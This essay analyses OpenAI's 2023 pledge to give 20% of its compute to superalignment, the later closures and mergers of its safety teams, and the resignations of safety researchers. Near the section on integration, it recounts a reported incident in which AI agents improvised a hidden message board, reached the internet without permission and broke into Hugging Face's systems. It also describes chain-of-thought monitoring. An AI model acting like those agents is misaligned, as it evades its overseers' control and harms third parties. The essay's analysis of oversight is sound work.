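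The choice of base matters even over the team's ten months. If compute triples smoothly over a year, the total in May 2024 is two and a half times the July 2023 stock. One to two percent of that total is 2.5% to 5% of the original stock, so by the end the team might have been receiving compute at the rate that "5% a year" requires. Averaged over the ten months, it would have had roughly 1.6% to 3.3% of the original stock. That is about a third to two-thirds of the required 5%, whereas 2% is only a tenth of 20%.

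Old chips, by contrast, would make the team's share of computing work smaller than its share of chips. If a chip in the oldest cluster did a third of the work of an average one, 2% of the chips would supply about 0.7% of the work. As OpenAI could point out, any share of the compute it had secured by mid-2023 was bound to be on ageing hardware by 2024, but that doesn't explain why the team got the oldest chips.

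### Which readings the evidence rules out

If the sources are right, the superalignment team didn't get a fifth of either OpenAI's total compute or, from the start, its 2023 stock. Kahn's sources addressed the 2023 stock directly, and all of them agreed. The team probably also got less than an even 5% of that stock each year, by a factor of between 1.5 and 5, depending on which compute total the New Yorker's sources were measuring against.

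The back-loaded reading fits the first year very well. Kahn's source gave "1% or 2%" as an example of what such a plan might provide early on, and Farrow and Marantz reported the same range two years later. The source may have been describing what the team was getting and looking for a reading that would make the pledge honest. But if the pledge was a promise to the team, OpenAI broke it even on this reading. It closed the team with more than three years left, before delivering the large final share of compute.

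If OpenAI promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment by any team, nothing published so far shows that it broke the promise. Kahn's sources and the New Yorker's both described only one team's compute. Other teams might have done alignment research with their own allocations, and the 25 people OpenAI moved elsewhere might have taken their projects with them. The period also doesn't end until July 2027, and by the illustrative arithmetic, OpenAI could still supply all of the smaller amount in the final year with less than 1% of its compute.

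How much the shortfall can show about the leaders' beliefs on risk depends on the share they intended to deliver that year. In the logarithmic model of the safety share, a cut from 20% to 2% implies that the value of safety work relative to everything else fell by a factor of about 12. If the leaders had intended 5% for that year and delivered 2%, the implied fall is only a factor of about 2.6. A good year for ChatGPT might explain a fall of that size, even if the leaders' views on catastrophe hadn't changed.

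### When the shortage began

Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's complaint that his team had struggled to get compute, and said access got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. But one said the trouble had been there from the start.

These accounts overlap, since a shortage can only get worse if there already is one, but they differ in emphasis and so suggest different causes. If the team was well supplied with compute until November and short afterwards, the likely cause is the crisis, in which Sutskever lost his influence at the company. If it was already short in August, when Sutskever was chief scientist and a director, the crisis can't explain that, and it is more likely that nobody had ever planned to deliver a fifth.

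Farrow and Marantz's reporting about Murati somewhat favours the early shortage. When Leike complained to her about compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, which would include July 2023, when the company made it. But the remark comes from a magazine's paraphrase of a private conversation, and an executive tired of an argument might have said it about a promise that had seemed realistic at the time. Leike also told the reporters that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". That fits a promise OpenAI valued for its effect on staff, though a sincere promise would have helped to keep them too.

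OpenAI's records could settle the timing quickly. The company reassessed budgets quarterly, so it would have set only one or two budgets between the pledge and the board crisis. If the team's allocation in those budgets was already around 1% or 2%, the single dissenting source was right.

### From one team to the whole company

On 22 July, two months after the team closed, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked for the steps the company was taking if the answer was yes and the actual percentage if it was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving a percentage by answering yes. The senators cited the original announcement in a footnote, but they left out the words "secured to date" and broadened superintelligence alignment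 to AI safety.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered yes in a letter on 31 July. NDTV reported that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% of compute for safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon's letter kept the pledge's limit to compute that OpenAI "had secured", but NDTV left this out. He added that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to a specific team. In the passage on the pledge, Kwon gave no figure for the compute delivered.

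Altman restated the pledge the next day in an X post, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next*. He wrote that, as OpenAI had said the previous July, it was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company".

| Version | A fifth of what | Over what period | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured by then | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
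| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | Several years | Safety efforts across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety efforts across the company |

OpenAI has a fair point about the team, because its 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute. People who describe the pledge as a budget for Sutskever and Leike's group go beyond what it said. But OpenAI's 2024 wording, "safety efforts across the company", is also much broader than the announcement. In 2023 OpenAI distinguished the problem it was pledging compute to from its other safety work, such as the safety of current products, while the 2024 wording covers both.

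Murati's reported answer to Leike also counts against the company-wide reading of the pledge. If OpenAI's executives had always understood it to cover safety work across the company, the obvious reply to his complaint would have been that the 20% didn't belong to his team. According to the New Yorker, she instead told him that the commitment wasn't realistic. Unless that account leaves out part of what she said, she seems to have accepted his view that the compute was for his team.

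The change of recipient matters because of what people can check. The superalignment team had a list of members and a line in a quarterly budget, so anyone who saw that line could say whether the compute had come. "Safety efforts" have no such edge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team uses 2% of a company's compute, alignment research elsewhere uses 1%, testing new models uses 3%, filters that block harmful requests use 4%, and training models on people's ratings uses 10%. That makes 20%, and the company has kept its promise without moving a single chip. Yet it would have trained on people's ratings anyway, for the sake of the product. (The extra compute that OpenAI's safety monitoring used in 2026 would count under Altman's wording, and probably not under the wording of 2023.)

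The couple in the flood story could do the same with their lender. After letting the policy lapse, they could claim they had promised to spend the money on looking after the house, and point to the new paint. The lender could no longer show that they had broken their promise just by asking the insurer, and would have to go through every bill and argue about which ones counted.

A wider promise can still be sincere. A leader who had changed their mind about method, and now thought that testing current models reduces the danger better than research on future ones, might well want the 20% to cover both. But that leader would have some reason to publish a breakdown, since it would show the compute going to the work they now thought most useful. OpenAI's silence about the breakdown is evidence against this explanation, but only weak evidence, because companies competing for chips have commercial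 reasons to keep such figures private.

### Who could settle it

An auditor would need OpenAI's inventory of secured compute from July 2023, its quarterly allocations since then, the log of flex requests, and a list of the projects it counts as safety work, preferably written before anyone asked for it. Allocations from early 2023 would also help show whether the pledge added anything to what safety research already received. Former employees can recall parts of this information, but only OpenAI has all of it.

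Courts might obtain some of these records. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, cites the pledge in a consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and Altman that is mostly about harm to ChatGPT users. It adds no evidence on compute, because its figures come from the New Yorker, and it makes two mistakes. It dates the pledge to 2022, and it alleges that OpenAI gave only 1% to 2% of its computing power "to the problem", although the New Yorker's sources were describing the team's share. The second mistake matters because OpenAI's defence depends on the difference between compute given to the team and compute spent on the problem.

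The state can demand documents if the case goes ahead, though that may be slow. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its security incidents with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. This is one side's account, and the dispute is about security. Compute budgets may be easier to get because they are ordinary business records, and OpenAI was reassessing them every three months.

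## Telling a reorganisation from a cut when a safety team is closed

When OpenAI closed the superalignment team, outsiders lost the only item in its compute budget that they might have been able to check, and they could no longer follow the team's work. A company will probably call a closure a reorganisation whether it keeps all the team's projects going under other managers or keeps the people and lets the projects lapse.

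### What to check

The simplest check is how many people still work on the problem. If 25 people worked on it before the closure and 25 still do a year later, the company has moved the work rather than cut it. Payroll doesn't show this, because it still includes researchers who have transferred to product teams and stopped working on the problem. In a growing company, a group that stays the same size also becomes a smaller share of the staff. OpenAI's staff grew nearly sixfold between November 2023 and 2026, so a group of 30 would have had to grow to about 175 to keep its share. Outsiders have to estimate these numbers from former employees' accounts, professional profiles and the names on papers.

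Researchers also need a budget, mostly for compute. When a company closes a team, it merges the team's budget into a larger one, so outsiders usually know less about the funding than they did before.

A named owner is someone whose job is to work on the problem and who has to answer for it if things go wrong. Outsiders can easily check whether there is one, since companies tend to announce appointments. But a company can pass this check by just giving someone a title, so it helps to ask what other duties the owner has.

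The power to delay a release is the most direct evidence of what leaders believe about risk, because they give up some control when they grant it. Outsiders can read a company's written rules about who may stop a model, but they rarely see anyone try to stop one.

The reporting line determines who can overrule the safety staff. If their manager also has to get the next model finished, every safety objection makes that manager's job harder. Outsiders mostly learn about reporting lines from leaked memos.

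Finally, anyone can read the research a company publishes after the closure, though it takes time to appear. A paper that comes out three months later probably describes the old team's work. Papers from a year or two later are better evidence of whether anyone still works on the old questions, unless the company has started withholding its results.

Working at the company may not make it much easier to tell a reorganisation from a cut. In April 2025 a former OpenAI employee wrote to the newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures were very siloed, adding, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

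### The two closures of 2024

OpenAI closed its superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team in October. Goldman and Kahn reported the first closure on 17 May, the day the news broke, and Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, announced the second when he resigned in October. Some later reports confuse the two closures, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) wrongly places both at the end of the year.

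The superalignment closure looked like a reorganisation at first. OpenAI moved the remaining members into its broader research efforts, and John Schulman, one of the company's founders, took charge of alignment research. He left for a rival, Anthropic, that August. The same month Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had already left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16 during the year. Part of his count must be second-hand, and it covers more people than the superalignment team. If he was even roughly right, this kind of research lost nearly half its staff in a few months without OpenAI having to dismiss anyone. The company could have hired replacements, but the low total suggests it hadn't yet done so.

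OpenAI did add some oversight. Eleven days after the closure became public, Fortune (2024) reported that the company had created a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Directors can delay a release, which a research team usually can't, but they don't run experiments on controlling systems smarter than people, so the committee could not replace the closed team.

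Some of the team's plan survived in another form. In its August 2026 account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it had already invested substantially in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out while it works and flags signs of misbehaviour. Before the incident, this monitoring covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. Sutskever and Leike had also wanted automated searches for bad behaviour, but as a check on a future AI researcher, whereas OpenAI now uses them on the models it already has. That shift could mean that OpenAI changed its view of method, or that it kept only the safety work its current products needed.

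By contrast, the AGI Readiness team considered the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and its members worried particularly about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. That work needs little compute, so the main question is whether anyone at OpenAI continued it.

### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell, a member of the AGI Readiness team, testified about this on 7 May 2026, called by Musk's lawyers in his suit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said that people on the closed teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI. She saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, and she left. Her account suggests that OpenAI was willing to keep the staff but didn't keep positions for their work, which is a cut by the headcount check. She was speaking about her own prospects, though, and colleagues with other skills may have fared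 better.

According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell also testified that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and that people there often talked about AGI and safety. She said it became more of a product company over time.

In one example, reported by NeuronFeed, Campbell testified that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said that the model itself posed little risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. If a partner could launch a model without waiting for the board, the board had less power than its formal role would suggest to an outsider. A reorganisation that keeps such a board may therefore preserve very little power to delay a release.

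Under cross-examination, Campbell acknowledged that significant funding was likely necessary. The Mendocino Voice reported that she made a narrower concession about compute, agreeing that commercial AI products required it but saying it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

The point about funding makes her testimony weaker evidence of what the leaders believe about risk. Someone who feared an AI catastrophe and thought OpenAI would handle the technology more carefully than its rivals would want the company at the front of the field, and would need revenue to keep it there. That person might turn a research laboratory into a product company without becoming any less afraid. Campbell was well placed to see what had changed at OpenAI but had much less access to the reasons.

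### Mission Alignment and the merger of July 2026

Ropek reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) that OpenAI confirmed the closure of its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. Descriptions of the team's purpose differ. Platformer wrote that the team existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission, whereas Ropek wrote that OpenAI had described the team's task as making AI systems safe and consistently aligned with human values.

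The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again. Its head of safety is leaving* calls Mission Alignment the successor to superalignment. Mission Alignment had seven people and superalignment had 25, so the smaller team is unlikely to have taken over the research programme, and closing it probably removed little technical work. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", which made him the closest thing to a named owner of the team's work. Five months later he told colleagues that he was leaving too.

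The July 2026 merger mainly changed the reporting line. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, in her role as vice president of research and safety. Zeff, a reporter at Wired, saw the memo. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left after the change. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

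By most of the checks, this was a reorganisation. The safety teams continued, with a named head and a named executive above her. Glaese already ran alignment, so OpenAI had not handed its safety staff to a product manager. In a statement about the merger, Chen promised safety "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. But that role doesn't necessarily include the power to stop a launch, and critics cited by The Next Web argue that safety staff inside a research division have less leverage to delay or block a product than a separate team would.

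Senior executives outside safety also left OpenAI that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Altman's deputy, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among those who left within about a month, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. One source told Axios the exits were an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Heidecke's departure would be stronger evidence of a cut if only safety executives had left. OpenAI had a permanent replacement ready for its chief revenue officer and only an interim one for Heidecke, but that could easily be a matter of timing.

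Axios also relayed a Wired report that the reorganisation of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models was messy. Such disorder counts as mismanagement and can delay safety work for months.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Aleksander Mądry set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to evaluate OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) was originally a summary of the Financial Times report, and now carries the denial and an apology for inaccurate information. The Next Web added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but left the original text unchanged and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

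| Question | Financial Times report, as summarised elsewhere | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No, OpenAI disbanded it | Yes |
| Who handles the separate risks? | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement |
| Who is in charge of them? | Not named | Saachi Jain, head of safety |

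In both accounts, OpenAI still does the work and has divided it by subject among senior people. No one disputes that Dylan Scandinaro has stopped being head of preparedness. Engadget understands this to be the only change to the team. He joined OpenAI from Anthropic in February and, according to The Next Web, now works on AI systems that improve themselves.

Whether the subject leaders and their staff still form one team remains in dispute. To an outsider, it matters more whether anyone works full-time on catastrophic risk as a whole. Scandinaro did until July. OpenAI says the responsibility now belongs to Jain, who also runs the rest of safety. After the Preparedness change, a named person is therefore still responsible for catastrophic risk, but her job is much wider than Scandinaro's was. Nobody appears to have been laid off, and neither account gives a budget or a number of staff from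 before or after the change.

OpenAI also didn't say in its statement whether Jain or the subject leaders can hold back a model. In early August the company slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities, so somebody there still had that power after the change. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

### The case for integration and the case against

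The argument for integration goes back to Altman and Brockman's May 2024 reply to Leike, which called for a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. On this view, researchers learn about safety mainly by testing real models and correcting what goes wrong, so they should work beside the people who build those models. A separate group thinking about systems that don't yet exist would discover its mistakes slowly, if at all.

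By 2026 OpenAI's executives could also cite speed as a reason to reorganise. In a memo reported by Zeff, Chen said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which left it with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". A safety review that begins once a model is finished either delays the launch or comes too late to change much. Brockman said the Preparedness change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The Next Web similarly argues that a central risk team can turn into a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

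The Next Web observes, however, that once OpenAI had divided the Preparedness work, no single team had a complete view of the risks. A model might look tolerable to both the cybersecurity lead and the people studying self-improvement, yet be dangerous because it combines both abilities. Someone with enough time and standing to object has to put the assessments together. Sandhini Agarwal had a role close to this at OpenAI. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that she was making all the decisions about which safeguards against risk were necessary. She left in July 2026, the same month as the merger and the Preparedness change.

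The Hugging Face break-in shows what can happen when nobody connects the warning signs. According to OpenAI, one internal team noticed in late May that an agent (a model working by itself on a task) was using a message board the agents had improvised. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. When the same activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling the response didn't know about the board or grasp its significance. They fixed the immediate fault and let the tests resume, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

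The timing means this example doesn't clearly support either side. The Financial Times and OpenAI both say the Preparedness team was intact until at least the end of July, so the warning failed to reach the right people even while a dedicated team existed. This suggests that having a separate team isn't enough, though it isn't a reason to split the team up further. OpenAI responded by writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. If OpenAI follows those rules, they may do more for safety than either arrangement of teams.

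The case for integration can also be tested. If leaders merge safety into research because they expect it to have more influence there, they should be able to name launches that safety staff changed or delayed. A company that merged the teams mainly to stop safety staff getting in the way would have no such examples. Publishing examples would embarrass OpenAI a little but reveal few commercial secrets.

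### What a run of closures adds

Lists of OpenAI's closed safety teams can make the pattern look more regular than it is, because they leave out cases where a team lost its leader but continued. In 2024, the company moved Mądry, who led the Preparedness team, to another research job, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The team continued without him, and it also continued after another change of leader in April 2025.

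| Team whose head left or moved | When | What happened to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Closed |
| Preparedness | 2024 | Continued |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Closed |
| Safety systems | 2024 | Continued under Heidecke |
| Preparedness | April 2025 | Continued |
| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Closed |
| Safety systems | July 2026 | Continued, merged into research |
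| Preparedness | July 2026 | Disputed |

A single closure after a resignation might only reflect who happened to leave, but several closures make a settled policy of dissolving separate safety teams more likely. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another, measures how strongly each closure supports that conclusion. Suppose a company with such a policy would close a team 60% of the time when its head leaves, and a company without one would do so 30% of the time. Each closure then favours the policy by 2 to 1, and each team that stays open after its head leaves counts against it by 7 to 4.

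If the two changes of July 2026 count as survivals, OpenAI has three closures and five survivals, and the whole record favours the absence of a policy by about two to one. If they count as closures, the record favours a policy by about six to one. The percentages are invented, and the cases are not fully independent, since the same few executives decided most of them. But the result depends heavily on how those two changes, which OpenAI describes as improvements, are counted.

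Even a proven policy of repeatedly dissolving separate safety teams would not reveal the leaders' beliefs. Executives who thought safety work was best done inside research teams would adopt that policy, and so would executives who found separate safety teams a nuisance. To tell the two groups apart, an observer would have to check after each closure whether anyone still did the work, what resources those people had, and whether they could stop a launch.

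Repeated reorganisation makes it harder to tell whether closing a safety team was a cut, because outsiders can compare headcount or budgets before and after a change only if the unit's boundaries stay the same for a while.

OpenAI's record can help someone decide whether to rely on its next promise. Superalignment had a four-year plan but lasted ten months. Mission Alignment lasted about sixteen months, and Scandinaro ran preparedness for about five months. Anyone who receives a commitment from OpenAI through a particular team should ask who will be responsible for keeping it if the team closes.

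## Reading departures and the reasons people give

Some people who resign from an AI company's safety teams explain why, and their explanations are among the few accounts the public gets from inside these companies. Commentators have often read resignations from OpenAI as a sign that its leaders stopped worrying about catastrophe.

A resignation is direct evidence of what the person leaving believes, but only second-hand evidence of what the leaders believe. Suppose the couple by the river have a lodger, who moves out and tells the neighbours that the house isn't safe. The lender now knows that the lodger fears a flood. To learn anything about the couple's beliefs, the lender has to ask what the lodger saw them do or heard them say.

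Inferring leaders' beliefs from the beliefs of someone who left takes several steps. An observer needs a list of everyone who left, because the people who give interviews are unlikely to be typical. The observer also needs to know how many people would leave in an ordinary year. The next steps are to sort the reasons people gave, note where they went, and consider what each person was in a position to see.

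### Who left and what they said

Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) named eleven people who had left the company's work on AGI safety by late August 2024, including Kokotajlo, her main source. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* added nine more that November. Some of the twenty may not have left by choice. Three of them, Leike, Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, voiced disagreement or distrust when explaining why they left. Sutskever, Schulman and Brundage made friendly statements on leaving. Neither article gives the other fourteen people's own reasons for leaving. Leike's resignation is only one of the twenty cases, so it is not enough to generalise from.

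Leike made two complaints in May 2024. He had disagreed with the leadership about "the company's core priorities for quite some time", as Goldman and Kahn reported, and his team had been "sailing against the wind" and at times struggling for compute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*. He said the compute trouble went back a few months, but that safety had taken second place to products "over the past years". If he was right about that, safety already ranked low when OpenAI made the compute pledge in July 2023, and the leaders' priorities need not have changed between then and May 2024.

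Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had quit in April. "I gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI", he told Vox, as quoted by The Decoder. He told Goldman that he had begun to consider leaving before the board crisis of November 2023. He therefore resigned at least five months after he began to consider it, so a burst of resignations in spring 2024 doesn't show that anything changed that spring.

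Ngo worked on AI governance under Brundage. In November 2024 he told colleagues that the events of the previous year had left him with many unanswered questions and made it "harder for me to trust that my work here would benefit the world". He said that this wasn't his only reason for leaving and that he had really enjoyed his time at OpenAI. He later said that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leaders was a significant factor in his leaving, but that the company's safety policies were not. He thought it was hard to know which policies were right, and that many that he and other safety staff had pushed for were more valuable as signals than for their direct effects.

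Sutskever wrote on leaving that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". He then founded Safe Superintelligence, which only does research on safe superintelligence, according to IT之家's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Nolan (2025), a Fortune reporter, noted that Sutskever had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. In private he had apparently been blunter. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) relays an account in The Atlantic that he said in 2023 that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". This reported remark suggests that he had lost trust in Altman, although his public statement suggests that he left because he wanted to do other work.

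Schulman said he was moving to Anthropic because he wanted to return to hands-on technical work. "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", he wrote in a message quoted by Fortune (2025). He added that the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he was leaving because he wanted to publish more freely than OpenAI allowed, and to be and appear less biased about the industry. He also felt he had already told the executives and the board most of what he thought the company needed to do. He still recommended working at OpenAI to many people.

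The quieter departures may vary widely, and people who gave no reason may still have had one. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy, left to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI. William Saunders, of the superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 without an explanation and answered "no comment" when asked for one. That August, he and Kokotajlo wrote to a California senator that OpenAI's objections to an AI safety bill did "not seem in good faith".

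The most recent case is David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told NPR that OpenAI's culture "is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

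| Reason given | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Lost trust in the leaders | Kokotajlo, Ngo |
| Disagreement over priorities | Leike, Robinson |
| Lack of resources | Leike |
| Wish for other work or more independence | Sutskever, Schulman, Brundage, O'Keefe |
| None given at the time | Saunders |

(Campbell, who found no post at OpenAI for the work she wanted to do, could go under either resources or other work.)

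These reasons bear on the five explanations in different ways. A disagreement over priorities could mean that the leaders' priorities changed or that they always differed from the leaver's. A shortage of resources could come from changed priorities or from mismanagement. Lost trust is harder to interpret. People who stop trusting their leaders may have concluded that the leaders make promises they don't intend to keep, which fits the explanation that a promise was never meant as a budget. Outsiders learn almost nothing about the leaders from someone who left simply because they wanted another job.

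### What the leavers could tell about the leaders' beliefs

None of these people said that OpenAI's leaders had stopped believing in the risk, but some readers drew that conclusion. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, suggested after the May 2024 resignations that the best explanation was that OpenAI "is no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously", and added that Leike had said as much.

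But Leike's complaint was about how the company acted, not about how likely its leaders thought a catastrophe was. As an executive who asked for compute and argued with Murati about it, he was well placed to see what the leaders decided, but less so to see what probability of disaster they had in mind.

Brundage had a better view of what the leaders believed, because he advised the executives and the board on whether OpenAI was ready for AGI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready, and that he didn't think this was "a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership". If he was right, the leaders still accepted in October 2024, five months after closing the superalignment team, that they had serious preparation left to do. This is some evidence that their beliefs about risk hadn't changed, but not strong evidence. A leader can admit to being unprepared for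 something while thinking it will probably go well, and can agree with an adviser without having to act on the advice.

Schulman's statement appears to contradict Leike's, but the two men ran alignment research in different months, and OpenAI may have supported the work more after Leike criticized the company publicly. Schulman may also have been polite, as people usually are when they leave a company they helped to found. But politeness explains silence about a grievance better than it explains praise. Schulman could have left out the sentence about support for alignment, just as Sutskever could have left out his confidence in OpenAI's future. Those sentences therefore deserve some weight, at least if both men were free to write what they liked.

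Kokotajlo had less access. He told Goldman that he didn't know what had gone on behind the scenes around the board crisis, and that it only "felt like" Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power since. But he did offer a theory that the majority and people's incentives shape views inside a company, so AI companies naturally conclude that it is good for humanity if they win the race to AGI. Leaders who believe this could still be very frightened of AGI and think it safest in their own hands. Kokotajlo reached the theory by reasoning about incentives, and he didn't report hearing a leader say it.

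Robinson came closest to describing a mistaken belief about the risk itself. He described OpenAI's method, which the company calls iterative deployment, as trial and error. The company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing with the systems' abilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Leaders who rely on this method presumably expect each failure to be small enough to learn from, so they must think either that a catastrophe without warning is fairly unlikely or that nobody has a better method. However, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived" this way, which suggests that the belief is long-standing and did not replace an earlier fear. His job also showed him finished models on their way to launch, but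 not necessarily how the company funded long-term research.

Leavers with a grievance might describe the leaders unfairly. Accusing leaders of knowing the danger and neglecting it is more damaging than saying they honestly changed their minds. Aggrieved leavers would therefore be more likely to blame the leaders' priorities, even if the leaders really had become less worried. This makes the absence of any mention of a changed belief weaker evidence that the leaders' beliefs stayed the same.

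Outsiders can correct for leavers' grievances by looking for points on which people who left on good terms agree with people who left on bad terms. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what they could publish. Brundage, who had helped write the company's publication rules and thought some limits reasonable, said the constraints had become too much for him. He attributed this to how closely people now examined everything OpenAI published. The two men left on very different terms, so their agreement makes it likely that publishing had become harder. But leaders might have restricted such research because they valued the company's reputation more than before, whatever they thought the risk was.

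### How many would have left anyway

Brockman has said that the departures aren't very unusual and that people examine them so closely only because OpenAI gets so much attention. He was answering questions about a series of executive exits in the summer of 2026, according to the South Korean report *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나* (정, 2026). Kokotajlo's 2024 count of AGI safety staff, which implies that 14 of about 30 people left, allows a rough test of his claim.

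Suppose that 25% of staff leave in a normal year. Out of 30 people, 7 or 8 would then go. If each person decides independently, the probability that exactly k leave is

C(30, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(30−k)

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 30. Adding this up for every k from 14 to 30 gives about 0.8%, or 1 in 120. On these assumptions, ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for the loss.

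The calculation overstates the case because colleagues don't decide independently. They follow a manager they like, or they see a friend leave and reconsider their own job. Suppose the 30 people form ten groups of three, and each group either stays or leaves together. At least five groups would have to leave for the loss to reach 14, which has a probability of 7.8%, nearly ten times the earlier figure. Members of the superalignment team had more reason than most to leave together, because they lost both their leaders and then the team itself within days.

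The 25% was also only a guess. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles, found that 67% of OpenAI's new employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 64% at Meta, 78% at Google DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic. These employees joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If the same fraction leaves each year, about 18% of OpenAI's new employees leave annually (1 − √0.67). A loss of 14 is more surprising at that rate than at 25%.

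Kokotajlo was also describing only the first eight months of 2024, which leaves less time for ordinary turnover than a full year would. The table shows the effect of each change.

| Yearly turnover and period | Expected to leave | Chance that 14 or more leave, deciding separately | Chance if they leave in threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, one year | 7.5 | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| 18%, one year | 5.4 | 0.03% | 2.2% |
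| 25%, eight months | 5.2 | 0.02% | 1.9% |
| 18%, eight months | 3.7 | 0.0005% | 0.4% |

The very small numbers in the third column deserve little weight, because they assume that people left independently of one another, which certainly wasn't true, and because they rely on Kokotajlo's rough count. He said that some of the superalignment team had moved to other teams at OpenAI where they could do similar work. If four of the 14 people he counted had only changed teams, then ten left the company. At an annual departure rate of 18%, the chance of ten or more leaving in a year is 3.4%, about a hundred times the chance of 14 or more.

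SignalFire's rate has weaknesses too. It covers all of OpenAI's staff, from sales to research, and people in their first two years may leave more or less readily than others. It also relies on what people report on LinkedIn. And this group drew attention because so many of its members had left. If AI companies have a hundred teams of 30, and each has a 0.8% chance of losing 14 people in a year, about one team will lose that many by chance, and someone will probably write an article about it.

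Even with all these allowances, ordinary turnover alone is unlikely to explain how quickly AGI safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. But the calculation doesn't show whether the leaders' beliefs about risk changed or their priorities did, because worried researchers would leave in either case. Mismanagement could also drive them out. All three explanations predict the departures much better than ordinary turnover does. But they predict them about equally well, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is close to 1.

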